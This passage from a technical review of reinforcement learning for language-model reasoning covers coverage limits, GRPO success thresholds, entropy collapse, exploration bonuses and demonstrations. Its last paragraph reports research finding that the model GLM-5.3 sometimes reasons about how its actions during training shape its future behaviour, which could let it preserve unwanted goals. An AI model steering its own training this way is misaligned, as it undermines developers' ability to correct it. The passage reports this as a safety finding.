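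On AIME 2024, the base model solved 93.3 percent of problems within 8,192 attempts, while the first ProRL model solved 83.3 percent. The lower score is weak evidence of lost reasoning ability, because 8,192 random guesses would include the answer to almost any AIME problem.

### Small gains, formatting and uninformative rewards

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for new abilities both in a model's answers and in its internal activity. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

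This is a mild test because the base model was already right in 23.5 percent of single attempts at these problems, so 64 attempts were very likely to include a success. The test shows that failing with the most likely tokens does not mean the model lacks an ability, but it provides little evidence about problems with a success rate close to zero.

To study internal changes, Du and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into features that people can often interpret. In a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the features that grew most concerned formatting, such as new steps and mathematical delimiters. Reinforcement learning raised a strict score, which required the correct answer in the expected format, from 5.0 to 17.5 percent. Adding the formatting features to the activity of the model before reinforcement learning raised that score to 19.2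 percent. A score that ignored format changed much less, but it rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent after a further 2,000 training steps, so longer training did improve the model's mathematics.

Some models even improve when the reward carries no information about correctness. If a reward is independent of the response, the average policy gradient is zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias, so any consistent gain must come from something else in the training. PPO's clipping is one possible source, because it limits probability increases much more for rare tokens than for common ones. This favours the model's usual strategy, which helps if that strategy is good.

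In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) describe this line of work as finding gains when the base model already has a suitable strategy. A model from another family may lack that strategy and gain nothing. A result from one base model can therefore reflect its pretraining more than the algorithm. Most of these studies use Qwen models, and Zhao and colleagues note that Qwen's developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in their pretraining data. Repeating an experiment with a second model family and an uninformative reward is a useful check.

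### How new strategies can emerge

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which they could check every step. A small model learned in pretraining to rewrite strings of letters with single rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens. At level 1, the ordinary solution just fits within this limit. Each higher level needs one more step, so the model has to find a shortcut.

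With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After GRPO training on only levels 1 to 3, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. It earned rewards on the easier problems, and what it learned from them carried over to the harder ones.

The model had learned to combine rules. For example, it went straight from "bae" to "a", skipping the intermediate step "bc". It first became more reliable with single rules. Combined steps became common after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps. The model reused the combinations it had found rather than depending on a new lucky shortcut each time.

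Fine-tuning on successful rollouts alone improved the model faster at first, but then progress stalled. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so a successful rollout could contain an invalid step, which fine-tuning then reinforced. GRPO also trains on failed rollouts, so it lowers the probability of an invalid step if that step is more common in failed rollouts than in successful ones for the same prompt.

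Pretraining still determined whether shortcuts emerged. They developed when the pretraining data contained long runs of simplifying steps. They did not develop reliably in a control with the same proportion of simplifying steps but shorter runs, so knowing the individual rules was not enough.

The researchers repeated the test by having Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. They first fine-tuned it to remove one gate at a time, using unfamiliar names for the gates. The fine-tuned model rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels within 16 attempts. It also applied one shortcut that training had never required, and did so correctly on seven of nine circuits.

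These results are direct evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than select complete solutions that the base model could already sample in practice. The token limit put the ordinary solutions out of reach, and reinforcement learning added a way to compress known steps. The experiments do not show a model acquiring a basic operation that it lacked.

### How many successes training needs

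In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare a useful action can be before reinforcement learning misses it. They trained small models on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80 percent of the time, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the key fails once, it may just have jammed, but after two failures it is usually better to try the hammer.

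When switching from the key to the hammer was common in the pretraining games, reinforcement learning improved the models' choices after both one failure and two. The probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22 to 10 percent after one failure and rose from 56 to 77 percent after two. The key earned most of the rewards, but reinforcement learning did not simply make the models choose it more often.

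The researchers then made the switch rarer in the pretraining data. When it appeared in at most one in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned it. In these runs, training reduced the small probability that the base model had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half. At intermediate levels of rarity, most runs learned the switch either for all nine tested combinations of obstacle and tool or for none.

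A calculation made before training predicted which runs would succeed. GRPO can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. If the base model does this on problem $i$ with probability $q_i$ per attempt, and each group has $N$ attempts, the expected number of useful groups is

$$\sum_i \left[1 - (1-q_i)^N\right]$$

A run's chance of learning the switch was about 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and about 90% with 80.

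Large groups did worse with the same number of attempts because they covered fewer problems. A budget of 102,400 attempts covers 25,600 problems in groups of four, but only 400 in groups of 256. The lock has changed in about one problem in 20, so 400 problems can provide only about 20 useful groups. Nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of four, compared with one of ten with groups of 256.

Longer training could teach a model a switch that had seemed impossible to learn. With four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appeared in one of 232 decisions, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. Continuing a run worked better than dividing the same budget among several new runs, because each restart lost the progress made towards the first successes.

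The count of useful groups remained the best predictor in 910 further runs with different optimizers, learning rates, model sizes and versions of GRPO, but the threshold changed. For example, a strong KL penalty raised the number of useful groups needed by about half. The threshold of 35 is therefore specific to this game and training recipe. The largest model had only 85 million parameters, and the researchers have not yet tested the count on a pretrained language model.

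### Knowing the parts is not enough

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes between a base model having the individual skills that a solution needs and having a realistic chance of producing the whole solution. The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both.

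Qu fine-tuned three small models in different ways and then trained each with GRPO. The table shows the success rate with one attempt before and after GRPO, averaged over three training seeds.

| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, never combined | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 4.6 → 31.1% |
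| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8% | 96.0 → 98.9% | 19.2 → 86.8% |
| First operation only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2% | 0.1 → 23.4% | 0.5 → 39.9% |

In the first row, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. The two Qwen models learned nothing from GRPO. Gemma did learn, because it could already solve six of 2,000 training problems within 64 attempts before GRPO, according to its training records. Successes this rare did not show up on the test set, so a benchmark score of zero does not prove that reinforcement learning will fail.

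The last row shows that testing skills separately can also mislead. These models could rarely perform the second operation on its own, but they sometimes used it correctly in a longer sequence, and GRPO reinforced those correct uses. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not yet show whether measuring separate skills predicts anything beyond the chance of a complete solution.

The framework helps reconcile the evidence. If the base model already produces whole solutions often, reinforcement learning mainly makes them reliable, as in most of the tests by Yue and colleagues. If the model has the skills but rarely produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning may produce solutions that were previously out of practical reach, as long as enough early attempts succeed for learning to start. If the model lacks a basic skill, more rollouts may not help, and it needs other training first.

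### Repairing the base model

Wang and Chen used failed rollouts to choose what that other training should contain. After a reinforcement learning run, they looked for short phrases that often appeared in wrong answers. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model on GSM8K, these phrases included "Let's recheck". For Qwen3 models on a wider range of problems, some referred to particular operations, such as finding the inverse of a matrix.

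Reinforcement learning did not remove these weak points. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.2 to 47 percent, but the share of rollouts containing the failure phrases stayed between 5 and 7 percent. For almost half of the affected problems, another rollout from the same group was correct, so the model could often find the answer another way.

The researchers searched public pretraining data for passages containing the phrases and collected 35 million tokens, a tiny amount by pretraining standards. They trained the base model on this text and then repeated reinforcement learning with the same settings. They trained a control model on the same amount of text, selected using neutral phrases.

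The targeted text beat the control in 10 of 11 settings, but the gains were small. On GSM8K, OLMo2 scored 38.2 percent with the targeted text, 36.2 with the control text and 37.4 with neither, averaged over three seeds. Scores varied by about one point between seeds, and most of the other settings had only one run. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a Qwen3-1.7B model's pass@32 was 91.2 percent before reinforcement learning and 90.6 after. With the targeted text it was 92.2, a difference of only a few problems.

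The extra pretraining helped more with operations the models lacked than with habits they used poorly. Qwen3-4B's rollouts that mentioned the inverse of a matrix were never correct before the extra pretraining, and about half were correct afterward. OLMo2 used the phrase "Let's recheck" almost four times as often, but its success rate when using the phrase rose only from 5.6 to 6.3 percent. Text can show a model how to invert a matrix, but a model that rechecks its work also has to find the mistake in that particular answer.

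## Exploring beyond what the model already does

*Exploration* means trying actions that do not currently look best, to see whether they are better. A learner that never explores keeps repeating the best behaviour it has found so far. Control algorithms mostly explore by adding randomness. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) also lists counts of visited states and curiosity among the usual methods. Randomness is much less useful for language models, because a good answer depends on many tokens that fit together.

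### Why random actions work in Atari but not in text

Deep Q-Networks explored Atari games by pressing a random button at least 10 percent of the time during training. With 18 possible actions, random pressing produces any particular sequence of four about once in 105,000 tries, and a simulator can run that many quickly. A wrong press often does little harm because the next one can correct it. HalfCheetah is even easier to explore, because any torques that happen to move the runner forward earn a reward immediately.

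Pressing buttons at random fails in Atari too when a reward depends on a long chain of correct actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb, jump and dodge through most of a room before scoring anything, and Deep Q-Networks scored almost nothing.

Random exploration works far worse for text. Choosing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 produces a particular sequence of four about once in $10^{20}$ tries. Random tokens also spoil the rest of the answer, since a single stray digit in an equation can invalidate every line after it. If a trainer replaced each token of a 1,000-token proof with a random one 1 percent of the time, the average proof would contain ten random tokens, and only one in 23,000 would contain none.

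Trainers therefore let the model explore by sampling from its own probabilities. Suppose a model starts a proof by contradiction once in 1,000 attempts. When it does, the words that usually follow that opening become likely, so one unusual choice can start a coherent strategy hundreds of tokens long, whereas a random token would not.

Sampling at *temperature* $T$ draws each token in proportion to $\pi(a \mid s)^{1/T}$, so raising $T$ makes unlikely tokens more common. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 90 percent, ten sensible alternatives share 9.9 percent, and 100,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1 percent.

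| Temperature | Favourite | Sensible alternatives | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 80% | 19% | 2% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

A temperature of 1.2 doubles the share of sensible alternatives but multiplies the share of nonsense by almost 20. With a large vocabulary, raising the temperature helps only within a narrow range.

### One success in 1,000 attempts

If a behaviour succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains a success is

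$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6\%$$

A batch of 128 such problems has about two useful groups. In the rest, every rollout fails, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. Learning is slow at first but possible, because each success raises the chance of the next one.

With a success rate of one in a million, the same batches of 2,048 rollouts would need about 490 updates to produce one success on average. Many language-model runs are shorter than that. Until the first success, the policy stays the same, at least on these problems, so the 490th batch is no more likely to succeed than the first. A better exploration method would have to make later batches usefully different from earlier ones.

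### How far clever exploration can go

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove a limit on how much such methods can save. They count the responses that the learner samples from the model separately from those for which it obtains rewards. The distinction matters when checking an answer takes an expert's time or a long computation.

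Their model of training is simple enough to analyse. A list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, describes each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the learner adjusts $d$ weights $\theta$ to change the policy:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\langle\theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta\bigr)$$

The theory covers a language model in which training changes only the last layer. It assumes that some choice of weights gives the best policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The learner can sample from the base model or from a policy with any weights it chooses, but it learns a response's description only by sampling that response.

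The key quantity is the *coverage coefficient*, the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

For a pass-or-fail task that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts, $C$ is about 960 with $\beta = 0.1$, close to the number of attempts the base model needs for one success. With $\beta = 1$, $C$ is only 2.7 because the stronger penalty keeps the best policy near the base model, so there is little new behavior to find.

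The theorem covers rewards that vary by at most 1. It states that any learner must either ask for rewards on a number of responses equal to at least an eighth of all possible ones, or sample at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{C,\ e^{1/(2\beta)},\ e^{\beta^2 d/2}\right\}$$

responses. The proof hides one good response among many for a single prompt. The learner can draw about $C$ responses from the base model until the good one appears. It can also try different weights, but these help only if they point almost exactly towards the hidden response, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with $d$. The middle term reflects the penalty, which limits how rare a response the best policy can favour. Because the theorem counts samples, it needs no unproved assumption about which computations are hard.

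Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model and collects rewards only when a pair differs in a way that earlier pairs did not. The number of rewards depends on $d$, $\beta$ and the accuracy required, but not on $C$. The number of samples still grows in proportion to $C$, so careful exploration cannot make up for a base model that almost never produces a good response.

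If coverage is one in a trillion, a learner in this setting needs about a trillion samples, provided the other two terms are larger. Real training can avoid this requirement because the theorem covers only one prompt in isolation. Practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones, and a written solution gives the model information it could not have sampled.

Exploration can also be easier because text is generated one token at a time. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half given the tokens before it. The model produces the whole answer about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, but from any correct prefix it produces the next correct token half the time. Foster and colleagues show that a learner that can return to a prefix and explore from there can rely on token-level coverage instead of whole-answer coverage, if we also assume that a policy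 of the same simple form can make the best choice at every token. The difficulty then shifts from finding a complete answer to estimating which prefixes are promising.

### Entropy collapse

The ordinary policy gradient works against exploration as training goes on. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which an increasingly concentrated policy tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new successes, and reinforces a still narrower set of behaviours. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines the result, *entropy collapse*, as a large fall in entropy to a very low level. It also finds that models whose entropy collapses further give less reliable estimates of their own chance of being right.

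Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the collapse in 11 open models from four families. They trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty. On average, the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of each run, used up 73 percent of the entropy and produced 76 percent of the total gain in performance. A simple formula connects the validation score $R$ to the entropy $H$:

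$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data but barely on the algorithm. The predicted ceiling is $b - a$, the score at zero entropy. For example, if $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.8$, a model with a starting entropy of 0.6 scores 25 percent at first, 45 percent after losing 73 percent of that entropy, and at most 50 percent. Cui and colleagues fitted the constants to the first 36 updates and predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1 percent.

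The same work explains the fall in entropy. If an update changes the score of token $a$ by $\Delta z(a)$, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\bigl(\log \pi(a \mid s),\ \Delta z(a)\bigr)$$

Entropy falls when an update raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, and rises when it raises the probability of unlikely ones. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If only the likely token leads to a reward, the policy gradient raises its score and lowers the other's, so entropy falls. If only the unlikely token does, the changes are reversed and entropy rises. A pretrained model's most likely tokens are usually right on the problems it can solve, so the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its score stayed mostly positive throughout training.

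The formula does not prove that losing entropy limits performance. A model also loses entropy as it becomes certain of correct answers, and entropy and performance both change steadily during training. The constants describe runs in which nobody intervened. When Cui and colleagues kept entropy high, scores rose, although the formula with the same constants predicts lower scores. The predicted ceiling therefore depends on the training recipe.

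### Why an entropy bonus works poorly

The traditional remedy in control is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the policy spread out. In HalfCheetah, this keeps the bell curves for the torques wide, and a wider curve still produces sensible movements. For text, the bonus favours nonsensical tokens over sensible ones. Suppose a policy is certain of one token. Moving 1 percent of its probability to a single sensible alternative raises the entropy by 0.06. Spreading that 1 percent over 100,000 nonsensical tokens raises it by 0.17, about three times as much.

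Cui and colleagues found both an entropy bonus and a penalty for diverging from the reference model ineffective. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes this to the huge number of possible tokens and the length of the responses. Its method, SIREN, applies the bonus only to selected tokens and positions, and it outperformed earlier entropy-based methods. Research reviewed in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that raising the sampling temperature delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it.

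### Changing which tokens the update strengthens

A gentler approach changes how strongly the update acts on different tokens. DAPO raises PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. This loosens the tight limit that clipping puts on rare tokens. It doesn't affect tokens whose probability is already above about 83 percent, because their ratio would stay below 1.2 even if their probability rose to 1. Raising the upper limit should therefore slow the fall in entropy, which fits the finding stated in the title of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

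Cui and colleagues instead limit updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a small fraction of these tokens out of the update. Their KL-Cov method keeps them but penalizes changes in their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the page with their code and results in an open-source training library, gives these scores for Qwen2.5 models, with averages over seven test sets.

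| Method | 7 billion parameters, average | 32 billion parameters, average | 32 billion, AIME 2024 | 32 billion, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Looser upper clipping | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's stayed more than ten times as high. The gains were larger for the larger model and on the hardest problems. Looser clipping helped the larger model on AIME but lowered its MATH-500 score by seven points. It made little difference on newer models. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the same average on Qwen3-4B with and without looser clipping, 55.8 percent. On Qwen3-8B, the average was 56.6 percent with it and 57.0 percent without it.

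Results over many attempts again measure the range of problems a model can solve better than single-attempt scores do. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO had the best MATH-500 score, 77.2 percent, when the models always chose the most likely token. But the models trained with KL-Cov and another method, EP-GRPO, solved 94.0 and 94.8 percent of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 92.6 percent for DAPO. The gap between DAPO and EP-GRPO, about 11 of the 500 problems, suggests that entropy control can preserve some alternatives, though a comparison between trained models cannot show that either found solutions the base model could not.

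The same study found that entropy predicted performance poorly. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0 percent on MATH-500. A model of the same size trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 percent to 0.2 percent between steps 3,600 and 4,000 and did not recover. Its responses had grown to the length limit, and almost none gave a final answer in the required format. Once nearly every rollout failed, the groups had no reward differences to learn from, and Clip-Cov had hardly any tokens to act on.

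### Training where the model is undecided

Another group of methods focuses on the tokens where a response could go several ways, such as the first word of a new line of argument. These *forking tokens* have high entropy and make up a small share of the text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* describes training only on them. *R^3* (2026), which reviews the idea, reports that it makes training more efficient and improves generalization. The gain comes from focusing updates on these tokens, since the method does not make the model try anything it would not have sampled.

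*UloRL* (2025) also skips tokens, but does so to preserve entropy. Most tokens in a correct answer already have a high probability, and raising it further teaches the model little while reducing its entropy. The method therefore skips any token in a correct answer whose probability is above a high threshold. Entropy then rose during training in all three models tested, whereas it fell steadily in the baselines.

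Giving uncertain tokens more weight in training does not always preserve entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* found that it can magnify changes in entropy, because the policy's probabilities can shift the most at these tokens. If one of several plausible tokens leads to success, a strong update can leave the alternatives with little probability.

Wrong answers affect entropy differently from correct ones. Suppose three approaches have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and the first keeps failing. If an update lowers only the first approach's score until its probability is 50 percent, the other two rise to 45 and 5 percent. Most of the freed probability goes to approaches that already had a reasonable probability, so little goes to nonsense.

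Tan and colleagues built a method on this effect. They first train only on wrong answers and remove the question from the text when computing the update. After 20 updates, Qwen3-4B changed its approach about 15 times as often as the untrained model and reflected on its work 6.5 times as often. They then switch to ordinary GRPO, because responses would otherwise grow too long for training to continue. The combined method averaged 57.5 percent with Qwen3-4B and 58.5 percent with Qwen3-8B, which is 1.7 and 1.5 points above GRPO. It also did better than GRPO when given many attempts, so part of the wider search remained after the second phase.

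### Rewarding a set of attempts

A trainer can also reward the policy for solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If $p$ is the success rate of one attempt, the gradient of this objective is

$$\nabla_\theta\left[1 - (1-p)^k\right] = k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

The last factor is the ordinary policy gradient. With $k = 8$, its weight is 7.5 for a problem that the policy solves 1 percent of the time, 3.8 at 10 percent and 0.06 at 50 percent. Training therefore concentrates on problems the policy rarely solves and nearly stops on those it solves half the time, before it removes the remaining alternatives.

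For any one problem, however, the average update under pass@k rewards points in the same direction as before. The objective rewards a second way of solving a problem no more than the first, and a problem that the policy never solves still gives no reward. Pass@k rewards therefore slow the collapse and distribute effort better, but they lead to new solutions only indirectly, when progress on one hard problem carries over to another.

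### Bonuses for novelty

A *novelty bonus* can guide the search before the learner has had any success. In a maze, the learner might earn an extra reward for entering a square it has rarely visited. Yang and colleagues class such methods as intrinsic motivation. These methods do not transfer directly to text, because almost every prefix longer than a sentence is new. A policy could collect the bonus forever by rewording the same idea, so the trainer needs to count something coarser than the exact text.

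An exploration bonus can be based on how rare a final answer is. Suppose 16 attempts at a problem are all wrong, with twelve giving the answer 70, three giving 72 and one giving 204. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from this group because every attempt has the same reward. If each attempt also gets a bonus of $0.1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times its answer has appeared, the bonuses are 0.03 for 70, 0.06 for 72 and 0.10 for 204. The update then moves the policy away from 70 and towards the rarer answers.

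GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the trainer's choice of a small bonus. When every answer in a group gets the same task reward, only the bonuses vary, and the division turns the bonus of 0.10 into an advantage of 3.2, compared with 3.9 for a single correct answer among 16. The policy would learn from an unusual mistake almost as strongly as from a success, so a trainer should omit the division or normalize the bonus separately.

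A more basic weakness of counting answers is that it can reward guessing. An AIME problem has 999 possible wrong answers, all of which are novel at first, and guessing is the easiest way to produce them. Counting is also harder to apply to proofs, which have no short final answer, and to programs, because two that fail the same tests may have nothing else in common.

The model's internal activity offers a finer measure. SpannerSampling uses this kind of novelty to decide which responses to check. If $v$ is the difference between two responses' descriptions and $\Sigma$ adds up the squared differences seen so far in every direction, the novelty of the pair is

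$$\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

Suppose 99 earlier pairs differed only in a direction that corresponds to wording, and $\Sigma$ starts with a value of 1 in every direction. Another pair that differs by the same amount in wording has a novelty of 0.1. A pair that differs by that amount in an unexplored direction, perhaps by using a different kind of argument, has a novelty of 1. Using this novelty measure reduces the number of rewards needed, but the base model must still sample the unusual response. How well the method works also depends on how well the internal description separates ideas from phrasing.

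In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) try to make this separation explicit by adapting a pretrained model to first draw a hidden code and then write a response that follows it. On algorithmic problems with several known methods, the codes came to match the methods and kept their meanings across problems. A trainer could then explore by choosing an uncommon code, which changes hundreds of tokens together, though Altabaa and Lafferty leave this use to future work. Their training preserves the base model's distribution, so the codes can make a neglected strategy easier to select but do not add strategies that the model lacks.

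### Help from outside the policy

When coverage is close to zero, trainers usually give the model information that its own rollouts could not provide, such as a *demonstration*, a complete solution by a person or another model. Supervised training on a demonstration raises the probability of every token in it. Even a solution that the policy would sample once in $10^{30}$ attempts therefore provides a useful gradient the first time the model trains on it.

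A trainer can also add a demonstration to a GRPO group. If all 15 rollouts fail, the demonstration gets an advantage of 3.9 and each failure gets −0.26, so the model can learn from a group that would otherwise have provided no signal. The update is no longer an exact policy gradient, because the policy did not generate the demonstration. Correcting for this would require the probability that the demonstrator gave to each token, which nobody knows for a human author.

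The prompt can include part of a solution and leave the rest to the policy. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the policy gets each one right half the time. It succeeds once in 1,024 attempts if it starts from the beginning, but once in four if the prompt contains the first eight steps. At that rate, 99 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. Once the policy has mastered the last two steps, the trainer can remove the eighth step from the prompt, then the seventh, and so on. Each stage adds one uncertain step, so the policy never has to get all ten right by luck.

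Giving the policy partial solutions to start from works only if it learns to produce those openings itself. In Fu and colleagues' test on very hard problems, partial solutions helped, but less than rewarding intermediate results did.

A *curriculum* presents easier problems first, without supplying solutions. It relies on coverage changing during training, as it did for the string-rewriting models of Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe. A badly chosen curriculum can do harm, because the easy problems may reward a strategy that fails on the hard ones, and the policy may have stopped sampling the alternatives before it reaches them.

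A stronger model can supply plentiful demonstrations in the form of solutions. In Yue and colleagues' tests, training on such solutions widened the range of problems a model could solve, but reinforcement learning did not. Tan and colleagues report a similar contrast. Their model got worse when they trained it on its own correct answers without the question, although earlier researchers had succeeded with the same objective on a teacher's solutions.

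These methods differ in how much the policy discovers for itself. A policy that copies a complete demonstration is imitating a solution somebody else found. Given a partial solution, it imitates the opening and explores the rest. With a curriculum, the trainer chooses the order of the problems, but the policy still has to find every solution by exploring. This difference matters most for problems that nobody has solved, because there are no demonstrations to copy. A curriculum can lead the policy towards solving such a problem, whereas relying on data from a stronger model leaves unexplained how that model learned.

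### Choosing what to try

A HalfCheetah policy explores by varying its actions at random, in a way the trainer sets, and cannot plan an experiment. A language model can read a record of earlier attempts, identify approaches it has neglected, and try those next.

Schmied and colleagues tested this ability in Google's Gemma 2 models. The models faced a row of buttons with unknown average payoffs and had 50 presses to earn as much as possible. With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried only 40 percent of them on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65 percent. They rarely tried a new button after the first ten presses. When the models did not write out their reasoning, all three tried about 25 percent.

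The models often failed to act on correct reasoning. Their written reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time, but in 64 percent of those cases they still chose the button with the best payoff so far. Reinforcement learning made them explore more, but they still didn't explore as well as a simple formula that adds a bonus for rarely pressed buttons. These are small models from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

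A model that can reason about which actions to try can also reason about how training on those actions will change it. The policy gradient reinforces only actions that the policy takes, so a model that deliberately avoids an action keeps training from reinforcing it. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons this way without prompting. For example, it considers that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later. They observed this in evaluation transcripts rather than records of training, and the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman suspect that the behaviour grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, but they have not established the cause. They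 warn that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve goals that its developers do not want.
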